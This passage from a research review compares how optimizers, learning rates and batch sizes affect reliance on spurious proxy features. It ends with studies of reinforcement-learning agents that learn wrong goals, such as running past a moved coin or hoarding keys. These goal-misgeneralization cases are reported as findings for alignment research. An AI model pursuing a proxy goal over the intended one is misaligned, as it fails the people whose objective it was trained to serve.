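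The likely reason is that a direction shared by many combinations receives gradient from all of them. Under SGD, it therefore grows much faster than a direction used by only one combination, and it fits the data before the others develop. Muon makes the updates equally large, so the shared direction no longer grows faster. Learning the strongest component first helps here because that component is the general rule.

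They next trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. With steps of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the network was then tested on steps of −2. With SGD, it did almost as well on these as on steps of 2. With Muon it did poorly, and networks trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed to miss the shared pattern.

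Dragutinović and colleagues connect this result to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in a sequence. In a simplified transformer, they proved that gradient descent trains one head at a time while simplified Muon trains all heads at once, which may spread related skills over separate heads. In the counting experiment, the SGD network relied mainly on one head and the Muon network used both more equally. However, Muon also failed when the network had only one head per layer, so spreading skills over heads cannot be the whole explanation.

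SGD's advantage also depended on the setup. It persisted with three or four heads per layer, but it disappeared when cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, replaced squared error. It also disappeared with layer normalization or feed-forward layers, which language models normally have, and SGD struggled with smaller heads. Muon did not generalize in any of these variants. The experiment shows that SGD can find a shared rule that Muon misses, but it gives little reason to expect the same in a standard language model.

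### Irrelevant inputs can change the ranking

Zhang and Liu provide a different kind of evidence that the ranking depends on the training conditions. Besides the parity tasks, they trained small networks on tasks with thousands of irrelevant inputs. In one, only 80 of the 3,124 inputs carry information about the label. Another 320 encode patterns unrelated to the label, and the remaining 2,724 are random noise. The examples fall into four stages of difficulty, and the hardest stage makes up half the data.

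Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimizer configurations, including variants of momentum, Adam and Muon. All of them scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on the hardest stage, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, so the inputs still reached the network but training could no longer adapt these weights to them. Accuracy on the hardest stage rose to 70.6% with momentum SGD, 68.5% with Adam and 69.0% with Muon. When they instead trained the network normally and blanked out the irrelevant inputs afterwards, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the harm had occurred during training.

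Chance correlations are a plausible cause. Among 8,192 training examples, every noise input correlates slightly with the label by accident. By Zhang and Liu's formula, the squared correlations sum to about 2,724/8,192, or 0.33. Together, the noise inputs are as useful for fitting the training set as a single input with a correlation of about 0.58, but they don't help on new data. However, freezing only the background weights did not help, and neither did freezing only the weights from the irrelevant patterns, so the noise cannot be the only obstacle.

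Another task has three patterns, which appear in 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. Freezing only the weights from the background inputs changed which optimizer did best on the rarest pattern:

| Accuracy on the rarest pattern | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

When all weights were trained, Muon led momentum SGD by 12 points, as the research on rare classes would suggest. Freezing the background weights removed the lead, although the pattern was just as rare. Rarity alone therefore cannot explain Muon's advantage here, which also depended on the network being able to adapt to noise.

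The averages come from three random seeds, and the 12-point reduction in Muon's lead was similar in each. The reason freezing helps is less certain. In the first task, freezing cut the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, so the effect could come from which weights Zhang and Liu froze or from how many. They say that a control with equally many trainable weights is still needed to separate the two.

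Two of their tasks also contain a proxy. In one, the label is the majority of 17 signs. Each sign alone matches the label about 60% of the time, while a single strong proxy matches it about 90% of the time in training. In the other, the task with the rare pattern, the label depends on a pair of signs, and the proxy matches it only about 65% of the time. Accuracy on conflicting examples shows how well each network resisted the proxy:

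| Task | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 17 signs | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Pair of signs | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

Muon relied on the proxy most in the first task, where reversing the proxy changed 74% of its predictions, and least in the second, where reversing it changed 7%. This supports the general claim that no optimizer is always more prone to shortcuts, but the first result contradicts the specific prediction. The proxy in that task is far stronger than any one sign, so SGD should have relied on it most and Muon least.

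Part of the answer may be that Muon equalizes singular directions, which need not correspond to the features a person would name. In a linear model with one output, the weight matrix has a single row, so its gradient has only one singular direction. That direction contains the proxy and all 17 signs in proportion to how strongly each is related to the label. Muon rescales the whole direction, so it does not strengthen the weaker signs relative to the others. Zhang and Liu's network has a hidden layer, so this reasoning applies only loosely. It could explain why Muon did no better than SGD, but not why it did worse.

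Optimizer rankings can also reverse on ordinary accuracy, with no proxy involved. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports that Muon did better than AdamW on a small language model but worse on a small image model. An AI system wrote all but one section of that paper. The result is consistent with the view that the data decide which optimizer does better, but the two experiments differ in more than the strength of their features.

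### Can anyone know which feature is dominant before training?

The prediction is useful only if someone can tell in advance which feature is dominant, which is sometimes possible. The analysis of the coloured digits used only the training images, so it could have been done before any training. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the routing task because the theory suggested that simplified Muon would do badly on it. But in both cases, the researchers had built the task or knew the competing features.

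In natural data, a feature's strength is harder to define. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how readily a network picks it up. Networks sometimes rely more on the less predictive of two features because it is more available. In the paper's experiments, this bias was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth. The dominant feature can therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

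*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability computed from a sample of 500 training examples. The measure rose when the researchers enlarged a patch that served as a proxy. On real datasets, it was higher for the labels implied by a shortcut than for the true labels. But the researchers identified those shortcut labels from the predictions of networks they had already trained, so the measure matched a known outcome, which is a weaker test than predicting one in advance.

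The argument also risks being circular. If "dominant" just means "the feature SGD learns first", the claim that SGD does well when the intended feature is dominant is true by definition. Avoiding this requires a measure of a feature's strength that does not depend on the outcome of training. Singular values provide one in linear networks, and pixel brightness provides one within a single experiment, but neither can be used to compare the strength of a bird with that of a forest background.

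Even with a reliable measure, a developer would have to know what the proxy is to apply it, and a developer who knows that can often balance the data or retrain the last layer instead of changing the optimizer. The choice of optimizer would matter most when nobody has identified the proxy, but that is also when the theory cannot be used to choose an optimizer. Training the same network with both SGD and Muon could reveal that the data contain competing features, because the two networks may favour different answers, as they did on conflicting images in the pixel experiment. A person would still have to decide which feature was intended.

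## The case that learning rate and batch size matter as much as the optimizer

Changing only the learning rate can alter how much a network relies on a proxy, sometimes by more than switching optimizers does. Most of the experiments described so far, however, compared update rules and treated the learning rate and batch size as details to tune.

### Raising the learning rate

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on eight datasets with known proxies. Two are synthetic. In the parity dataset, the label depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the proxy is whether a shorter string does. In the other, the network has to tell moons from stars, and the proxy is the quadrant in which the shape appears.

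Four more datasets modify standard images. Colored MNIST has coloured digits, and Double MNIST pairs a dim digit with a brighter one that serves as the proxy. MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of the images that join a digit to a photograph. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of image damage predicts the object. The last two datasets are CelebA and Waterbirds.

In most runs, Barsbey and colleagues used SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They raised the rate until training diverged or test accuracy collapsed. Except on CelebA and Waterbirds, they tested on data where the proxy had no connection to the label, so a model that used only the proxy would score about 10% on the ten-class datasets. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning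 rates:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.7–76.1% | 88.2–91.5% | 68.3–91.5% | 55.7–86.4% |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5% | 84.0–94.6% | 85.4–95.6% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9% | 43.6–48.5% | 35.2–47.8% | 36.3–45.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4% | 24.5–41.7% | 26.2–47.5% | 23.3–34.4% |

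Conflicting examples made up 2.5% of the training data in the first two rows. In the other rows they made up 10%, or 25% for the fully connected networks, because these tasks were harder for those networks. On the two digit datasets, the learning rate mattered most for the largest networks. It made almost no difference for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. On the parity task, accuracy ranged from 55.3%, barely better than guessing, to 85.7%.

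The effect was smaller on natural images. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA with AdamW, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. They report a similar pattern on Waterbirds. They also found it when training ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST with Adam, so the pattern is not specific to SGD.

One of their checks allows a rough comparison of the effects of learning rate and optimizer. They trained ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST with PSGD, an optimizer that rescales the gradient with a matrix it updates during training. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% across learning rates, a difference of 69 percentage points. With SGD, the difference across learning rates was 31 points, while the best results with the two optimizers differed by 7. The ranges probably include learning rates that few people would choose, since those for PSGD spanned a factor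 of 10,000. The PSGD runs also used a different learning rate schedule. Even so, the learning rate can clearly matter as much as the optimizer.

### Other ways to take larger steps

Barsbey and colleagues then kept the learning rate low and varied one other setting at a time. The table gives ResNet-18's best accuracy in each case. At the unhelpful end of each range, the model scored 68% to 73% on Colored MNIST, 85% to 88% on Double MNIST, and 24% to 26% on MNIST-CIFAR.

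| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Focal loss, which emphasizes hard examples | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |

A high learning rate did best on two of the three datasets, but most of the other settings came close. Combining it with an L2 penalty did better than either alone, reaching 94.3%, 97.8% and 48.3%.

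Theory would predict this similarity for batch size and momentum. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) reviews a standard approximation in which SGD follows a smooth path with added random noise, whose size depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Cutting the batch from 100 examples to 3 therefore resembles raising the learning rate about 33-fold. Momentum also enlarges the steps. If the gradient stays the same, momentum μ eventually multiplies each step by 1/(1 − μ), so raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99 makes the steps 90 times larger. For SGD, learning rate, batch size and momentum are therefore partly interchangeable.

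The learning rate matters most early in training. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps, which is only two passes through the data with batches of 100. The network still got nearly all the accuracy it would have gained from the high rate.

They suspect that large learning rates improve accuracy on such ordinary datasets partly by reducing reliance on unidentified proxies. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction and found that networks trained at higher learning rates relied less on backgrounds in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is weaker evidence than a test that changes the background, because it depends on the estimates being accurate.

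### Why confident mistakes can help

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of a high learning rate to the examples on which the proxy is wrong. Networks learn a simple proxy early at any learning rate, but a high rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly. The network then becomes very confident, even on those examples it gets wrong, and these mistakes dominate the loss.

Suppose 2.5% of the examples conflict with the proxy and the model follows the proxy with equal confidence everywhere. Its margin is k on the examples where the proxy is right and −k on the others. With the logistic loss, the conflicting examples' share of the total loss is

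0.025 log(1 + eᵏ) / [0.025 log(1 + eᵏ) + 0.975 log(1 + e⁻ᵏ)]

Training updates the weights using gradients, not the loss value, so the table also gives the conflicting examples' share of the summed gradient magnitudes with respect to the model's output. The calculation uses the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), by which the logistic loss scales each example's gradient.

| Size of the margin, k | Share of the loss | Share of the pull |
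|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

If the model had only one weight, on the proxy, the conflicting examples and all the others would pull equally hard at a margin of ln(0.975/0.025), or about 3.7. Small steps would bring the model to that margin, where it would settle. A large step could carry it well past, and the conflicting examples would then pull it back. At a margin of 5, they would pull almost four times as hard as all the other examples combined.

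A real network can respond to this pressure by learning the intended feature or by memorizing the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues argue that at a low learning rate the pressure stays weak, so the network keeps the proxy and memorizes the exceptions. At a high rate, they argue, large corrections repeatedly disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the proxy. In one of their runs, a single large update undid a neuron's growing reliance on the proxy.

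Barsbey and colleagues' main evidence is a strong correlation, across ResNet-18 runs, between test accuracy and the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. The learning rate affects both, so the correlation alone does not prove that one causes the other. Puli and colleagues had suggested instead that large learning rates make margins more equal across examples. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite, with the average losses of matching and conflicting examples further apart at the high learning rate.

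The mechanism cannot work when the training data, like CoinRun's training levels, contain no examples where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. The share of the loss from such examples is then zero at every margin, and greater confidence in the proxy only shrinks the gradients that might have led the network to learn something else.

Training examples that conflict with a proxy do not always stop a network from relying on it. In experiments by Harshay Shah and colleagues, networks kept relying on a simple but noisy feature at every learning rate and batch size tried. Large steps may move a network away from a proxy only if the network can readily learn the intended feature.

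### Small batches make Muon more like gradient descent

Batch size can also change how an optimizer behaves. When Muon uses the full dataset at each step, it learns strong and weak components together, but Jacobs and Burkholz showed in October 2026 that noise from small batches can make it learn them one by one, as gradient descent does.

In the simplified setting, Muon takes the sign of each component's gradient. Without noise, a component with a gradient of 4 and one with a gradient of 1 both get a step of +1. If each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the stronger component's measured gradient is positive in 66% of batches and negative in 34%, so its average step is 0.31. The weaker component's is positive in only 54%, so its average step is 0.08. The ratio of the average steps is then close to the 4 to 1 ratio of the gradients.

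For a true gradient a and normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the average step is

average of sign(a + noise) = erf(a / (s√2)) ≈ 0.8 a/s when a is much smaller than s

Here erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve that replaces the jump of the sign function. Near zero it is almost a straight line, so the average step there is roughly proportional to the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise variance falls in proportion to the loss, so this linear approximation holds throughout training if the noise is strong enough. A similar result holds for noise with frequent extreme values.

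The smoothing only partly restores the order of learning in a two-layer linear network. In the earlier example, the components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001. By Jacobs and Burkholz's formula, the weak component is 19% learned when the strong one is half-learned, compared with 0.8% for gradient descent and 100% for full-batch Muon. Adding layers makes the separation sharper. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained an actual two-layer network on one example at a time, the delays between components were longer than the theory predicts. They suggest that real batch noise has structure their model leaves out.

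Noise from small batches can also change the final solution. A 20-layer linear network with more weights than training examples was trained to recover a rule that used only 5 of 100 inputs. Full-batch sign descent fitted the data with a rule spread over many inputs, while sign descent on single examples recovered the correct rule. In a two-layer network, small batches brought the solution closer to the correct rule but did not fully recover it.

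To look for the effect in larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. The effective rank is 2 for a matrix with two equal singular values and close to 1 if one singular value is far larger than the rest. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon, using three learning rates and batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest.

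The effect was much weaker in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of web text. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%, at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose in proportion. Both increases are larger than the variation between random seeds, but they are too small to suggest a major change in what the model learned.

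A lower effective rank also does not show that a network relies less on a proxy, since a network that uses only a bright pixel may need very few directions. Dragutinović and colleagues' argument implies that if small batches restore Muon's preference for strong components, small batches should help when the intended feature is dominant and hurt when the proxy is. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments with SGD, however, small batches reduced reliance on dominant proxies. Both can be true, because SGD already prefers strong components, so small batches have no lost preference to restore. Training Muon at several batch sizes on data with a known proxy would show which effect is larger, but neither group ran that experiment.

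### Sharpness-aware minimization, weight decay and stopping time

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) temporarily moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that the temporary move weakens well-learned features the most. This counteracts gradient starvation, because examples that the network already classifies correctly using an easy feature contribute more to the gradient, and the network takes relatively larger steps towards harder features.

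They compared how well each feature could be decoded from networks trained with SAM and with SGD. On CelebA, SAM reduced the error for hair colour, the intended feature, from 10.9% to 8.7%, and the error for gender, the proxy, from 20.9% to 15.1%. On Waterbirds, SAM reduced the error for the bird from 11.7% to 7.8%, while the change for the background was within the variation between runs. SAM improved the representation of both intended features and, on CelebA, the proxy, but these tests do not show which feature the original networks used to make predictions.

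Barsbey and colleagues have since tested whether a variant of SAM improves accuracy when the proxy is uninformative. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.7% to 91.0% on Colored MNIST, a gain close to that from changing the learning rate, but only from 26.3% to 34.1% on MNIST-CIFAR.

Weight decay seems to affect mainly how the last layer weighs the features. In Izmailov and colleagues' 2022 experiments on CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest decoded accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that a strong L2 penalty improved worst-group accuracy only in large models trained with extra weight on the rare groups. Ordinary training did badly at every penalty strength they tried. In Barsbey and colleagues' table, however, the large gains from L2 penalties came from ordinary training, so the benefit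 depends on the data or the network.

Weight decay can also matter when training uses masks to mark which parts of the input the network should ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines such methods. On the DecoyDERM dataset, weight decay was one of the most influential settings, and the accuracy of four methods hardly depended on how many masks were available.

Stopping time has a similar effect on the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 46.1% at the end of training but 76.8% at an earlier checkpoint. Decoded accuracy differed by only 1.3 points (88.3% and 89.6%), so the final network still represented hair colour, but its last layer weighted it less well. They chose the earlier checkpoint by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires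 knowing the proxy.

The networks trained with Adam on the staircase task stopped relying on the proxy only late in training, so stopping early is not always better. Comparing both optimizers after the same number of steps can therefore favour either one, depending on the number chosen.

### Is "Adam against SGD" a well-posed comparison?

Whether models trained with Adam or SGD rely more on proxies depends on the other training settings. If ε can also vary, the two optimizers aren't even distinct, since Adam with a very large ε behaves like SGD with momentum.

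The ranking of optimizers can depend on batch size even when each one is tuned separately. Dang and colleagues trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with Adam, Muon and three other optimizers, and retuned each one at every batch size. SOAP, which like Muon treats weights as matrices, had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. With batches of 2 million, it fell to third place, behind Shampoo (an older matrix method) and Muon.

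They explain this with a simplified model of training that compares SGD with Newton's method, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves less. The larger steps speed up learning in those directions but also amplify the noise there. Dang and colleagues proved that SGD can do better with small batches, where the noise is strong, and Newton's method with large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum. Their results concern loss rather than proxies, but the smoothing that Jacobs and Burkholz describe is a reason to expect that batch size also affects feature learning differently for different optimizers.

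There is also no reliable formula for adapting settings from one batch size to another. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings in language modelling and 648 in image classification. The best rule differed between the two tasks, and between batch sizes within a task.

A comparison of complete training recipes, such as Adam and SGD with stated learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and stopping times, is well-defined, but its result applies only to those recipes. A claim about the optimizers themselves requires measuring accuracy on conflicting examples across a range of settings, and it holds only if one optimizer stays ahead over most of that range. One run of each optimizer is not enough. On Colored MNIST, SGD's accuracy ranged from 56% to 86% and PSGD's from 24% to 93%, so the choice of learning rates could make either optimizer look better.

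## The case that environments, training history and chance settle an agent's goal

Researchers who study agents usually attribute a wrong goal to the training environment, to what the agent learned earlier, or to chance. An agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data by acting and collecting rewards. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) computes gradients from this data, and an optimizer uses them to change the weights, as it would in a classifier. The optimizer could therefore also influence which goal the agent learns. There is strong evidence that the environment, earlier learning and chance matter, but the main studies that provide it did not compare optimizers.

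### Proxies in games and mazes

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin could have learned to move right or to find the wall at the end of the level. To test which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

A PPO agent has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. Here both used the same image-processing layers, and Adam trained them together. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent touched the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But the actor moved the agent through the wall and kept it going right in all 114 cases. The same optimizer and the same experience produced two different proxies in one agent, so some of the difference between proxies must come from what each part of a network has to predict.

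Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

In a third environment, the agent had to collect keys and use them up opening chests, and only the chests earned reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. It sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Collecting keys is a useful step towards the reward and gives an agent something to learn from before it opens its first chest.

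An agent can also have more than one goal. In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined the inside of a maze-solving network and found that it pursued several goals depending on the context. Researchers therefore learn more by measuring how often an agent follows a proxy than by labelling its goal as right or wrong.

These examples show that agents can learn proxies, but not how often they do, because researchers designed many of the environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work.

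### How much variety an agent needs

Small changes to the CoinRun levels were enough to change the agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often in the test levels, and more randomization strengthened the effect.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the share of unusual levels. When the coin was always at the end, their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not, so it was collecting coins only by accident. When they spread the coin over the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere, including in the first 80%, where it had never seen a coin. So training did not have to cover every test position, as long as it made running to the end a less reliable way to earn reward.

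In mazes, agents needed more varied training before they stopped using location as a proxy for the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until it was quite large.

In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, episode length determined how varied the training was. An agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to destroy the monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields worked about as well as preferring them only in danger. In 200-step tests, agents trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step ones,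 because their training also included time without monsters.

The two CoinRun studies happen to offer a rough comparison of optimizers. Langosco and colleagues used Adam, Shah and colleagues used RMSProp, and both sets of agents ran to the end of the level when the coin had always been there during training. But the studies also used different networks and reinforcement learning algorithms, and both optimizers are adaptive. Their agreement shows that the failure does not depend on one exact setup, but not whether it would also occur with plain SGD.

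Optimizers are also hard to compare in a setting where nearly every agent fails. When the coin is always at the end, an optimizer would need a strong bias to keep an agent from learning to run right. That bias could matter more at intermediate levels of variety, where some agents learn the intended goal and others learn the proxy.

### Preferences that change with the random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In reinforcement learning it usually determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to study how much the seed matters.

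The original test with the yellow line and the yellow gem had a flaw. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear completely in about half the levels but the gem in only about 20%. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from agents that could not see the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. This cut training time per agent from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents in each main condition, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

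After training on a yellow line, most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Both groups navigated well, so retraining with a different seed could change an agent's goal without making it less capable.

Computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. A green line looks just like the training line to an agent that relies on green, while an agent that relies on red has trouble seeing the green line but can easily see the yellow gem. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

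To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a plain black background, where the yellow line was equally visible in the red and green channels. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. In a further test, 100 agents learned to find a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

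Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with ten seeds would probably have missed this preference.

These results show that chance can determine a goal when the optimizer is fixed, but the optimizer could still affect how much chance matters. Suppose a simplified network sees the same signal in the red and green channels, and its output is

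a₁² × red + a₂² × green

The squares stand for two layers with equal weights, as in the earlier two-layer model. Training has to bring a₁² + a₂² from near zero to 1. Gradient descent with small steps changes each a in proportion to its current size, so the ratio between the two channels stays constant. If a₁² happens to start at 0.001 and a₂² at 0.0001, red ends up supplying 91% of the output and green 9%. Sign descent increases both by the same amount at every step, so red ends up with 52% and green with 48%.

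Neither method would favour red over green on average, because either channel could start ahead. But gradient descent preserves this accidental advantage, while sign descent almost erases it. If real agents behaved like this, those trained with SGD would differ more from seed to seed than those trained with Adam. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied only the seed, so their data can't be used to test this prediction. They don't name their optimizer, but they started from Langosco and colleagues' code, which used Adam.

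### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's goal can also depend on what it learned before its current task. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent learned continuously, without resets, to chop trees that grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. It then cut down nearly every tree and received almost no reward for a long time. More experience eventually corrected its goal, and it learned to leave enough trees standing.

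In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one goal and then another. Each goal was an object in a maze with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then copied these agents and trained each copy on one of eight objects. This gave 108 agents for the main analysis. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes never used as goals in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

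The agents chose between objects surprisingly consistently, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted which object the agent would prefer in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average covers 298 agents, including those trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

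Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, and agents retained preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Earlier goals could also interfere with learning later ones. If an agent had already learned to seek a red object of another shape, training it on a red cross strengthened its preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that a network has already learned leaves little gradient for learning others.

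Their predictive model treats an agent as a short list of numbers, one for each colour and shape. In its simplest form, an object's value v is the sum of the numbers for its two features, and the probability that the agent goes to the object instead of reaching nothing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Simulated training raises the numbers for the goal's colour and shape until v reaches a fixed target. If the target is 1, all numbers start at zero and both features are equally easy to learn, the results are:

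| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, red already gives the cross a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. Training adds only the missing 0.5, which it splits between red and cross. The preference for crosses is therefore half as strong as it would be without the first stage. The preference for diamonds stays because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the two goals share no feature, neither blocks the other and their order makes no difference.

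The full model adds a table of saliencies, describing how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how training on one feature affects others. Brown and Young fitted one table to all 298 agents, and the model then identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version given only the last training goal scored 77.3%, and a version given both goals but not their order scored 87.1%. The earlier goal therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the goals made little difference overall.

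The model also predicted outcomes for agents with longer training histories than those used to fit it. When it was fitted only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a model that gave every outcome the same probability.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change a preference, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than the behaviour of any single agent. Brown and Young list the learning rate and batch size but do not name the optimizer. All their agents had the same training settings, so any effect of the optimizer would be included in the fitted saliencies and could not be separated out. Training the same agents with a second optimizer and refitting the saliencies would show whether some features become easier to learn.

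### Average reward and worst-case regret

Training an agent on a wider range of levels requires someone to know which levels to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a method that searches for them automatically. Regret is the difference between the best reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest regret, whereas ordinary training maximizes average reward.

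Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and only 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner, and otherwise plays perfectly, loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it could stop with this agent. But the agent's regret can be close to 1 in a level where it ignores the cheese. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would show it those levels repeatedly, however rare they were originally.

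Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. When levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, an agent that pursues the proxy can come within a given distance ε of the best average reward. Under minimax regret, an agent that pursues the proxy cannot come within ε of the optimum, provided it can observe the whole level. An agent that observes the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training.

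The first theorem shows that an agent with the wrong goal is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. When several agents are good enough by average reward, the optimizer's implicit bias could help determine which one training reaches. Minimax regret rules out agents that do badly in any of the available levels, so the optimizer can affect the goal much less. This guarantee holds only if the adversary can find or create levels that distinguish the goals and the reward in those levels is correct. Group DRO similarly trains a classifier on its worst group, but it needs group labels.

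Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared ordinary training with two methods that store high-regret levels and train on them more often. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones.

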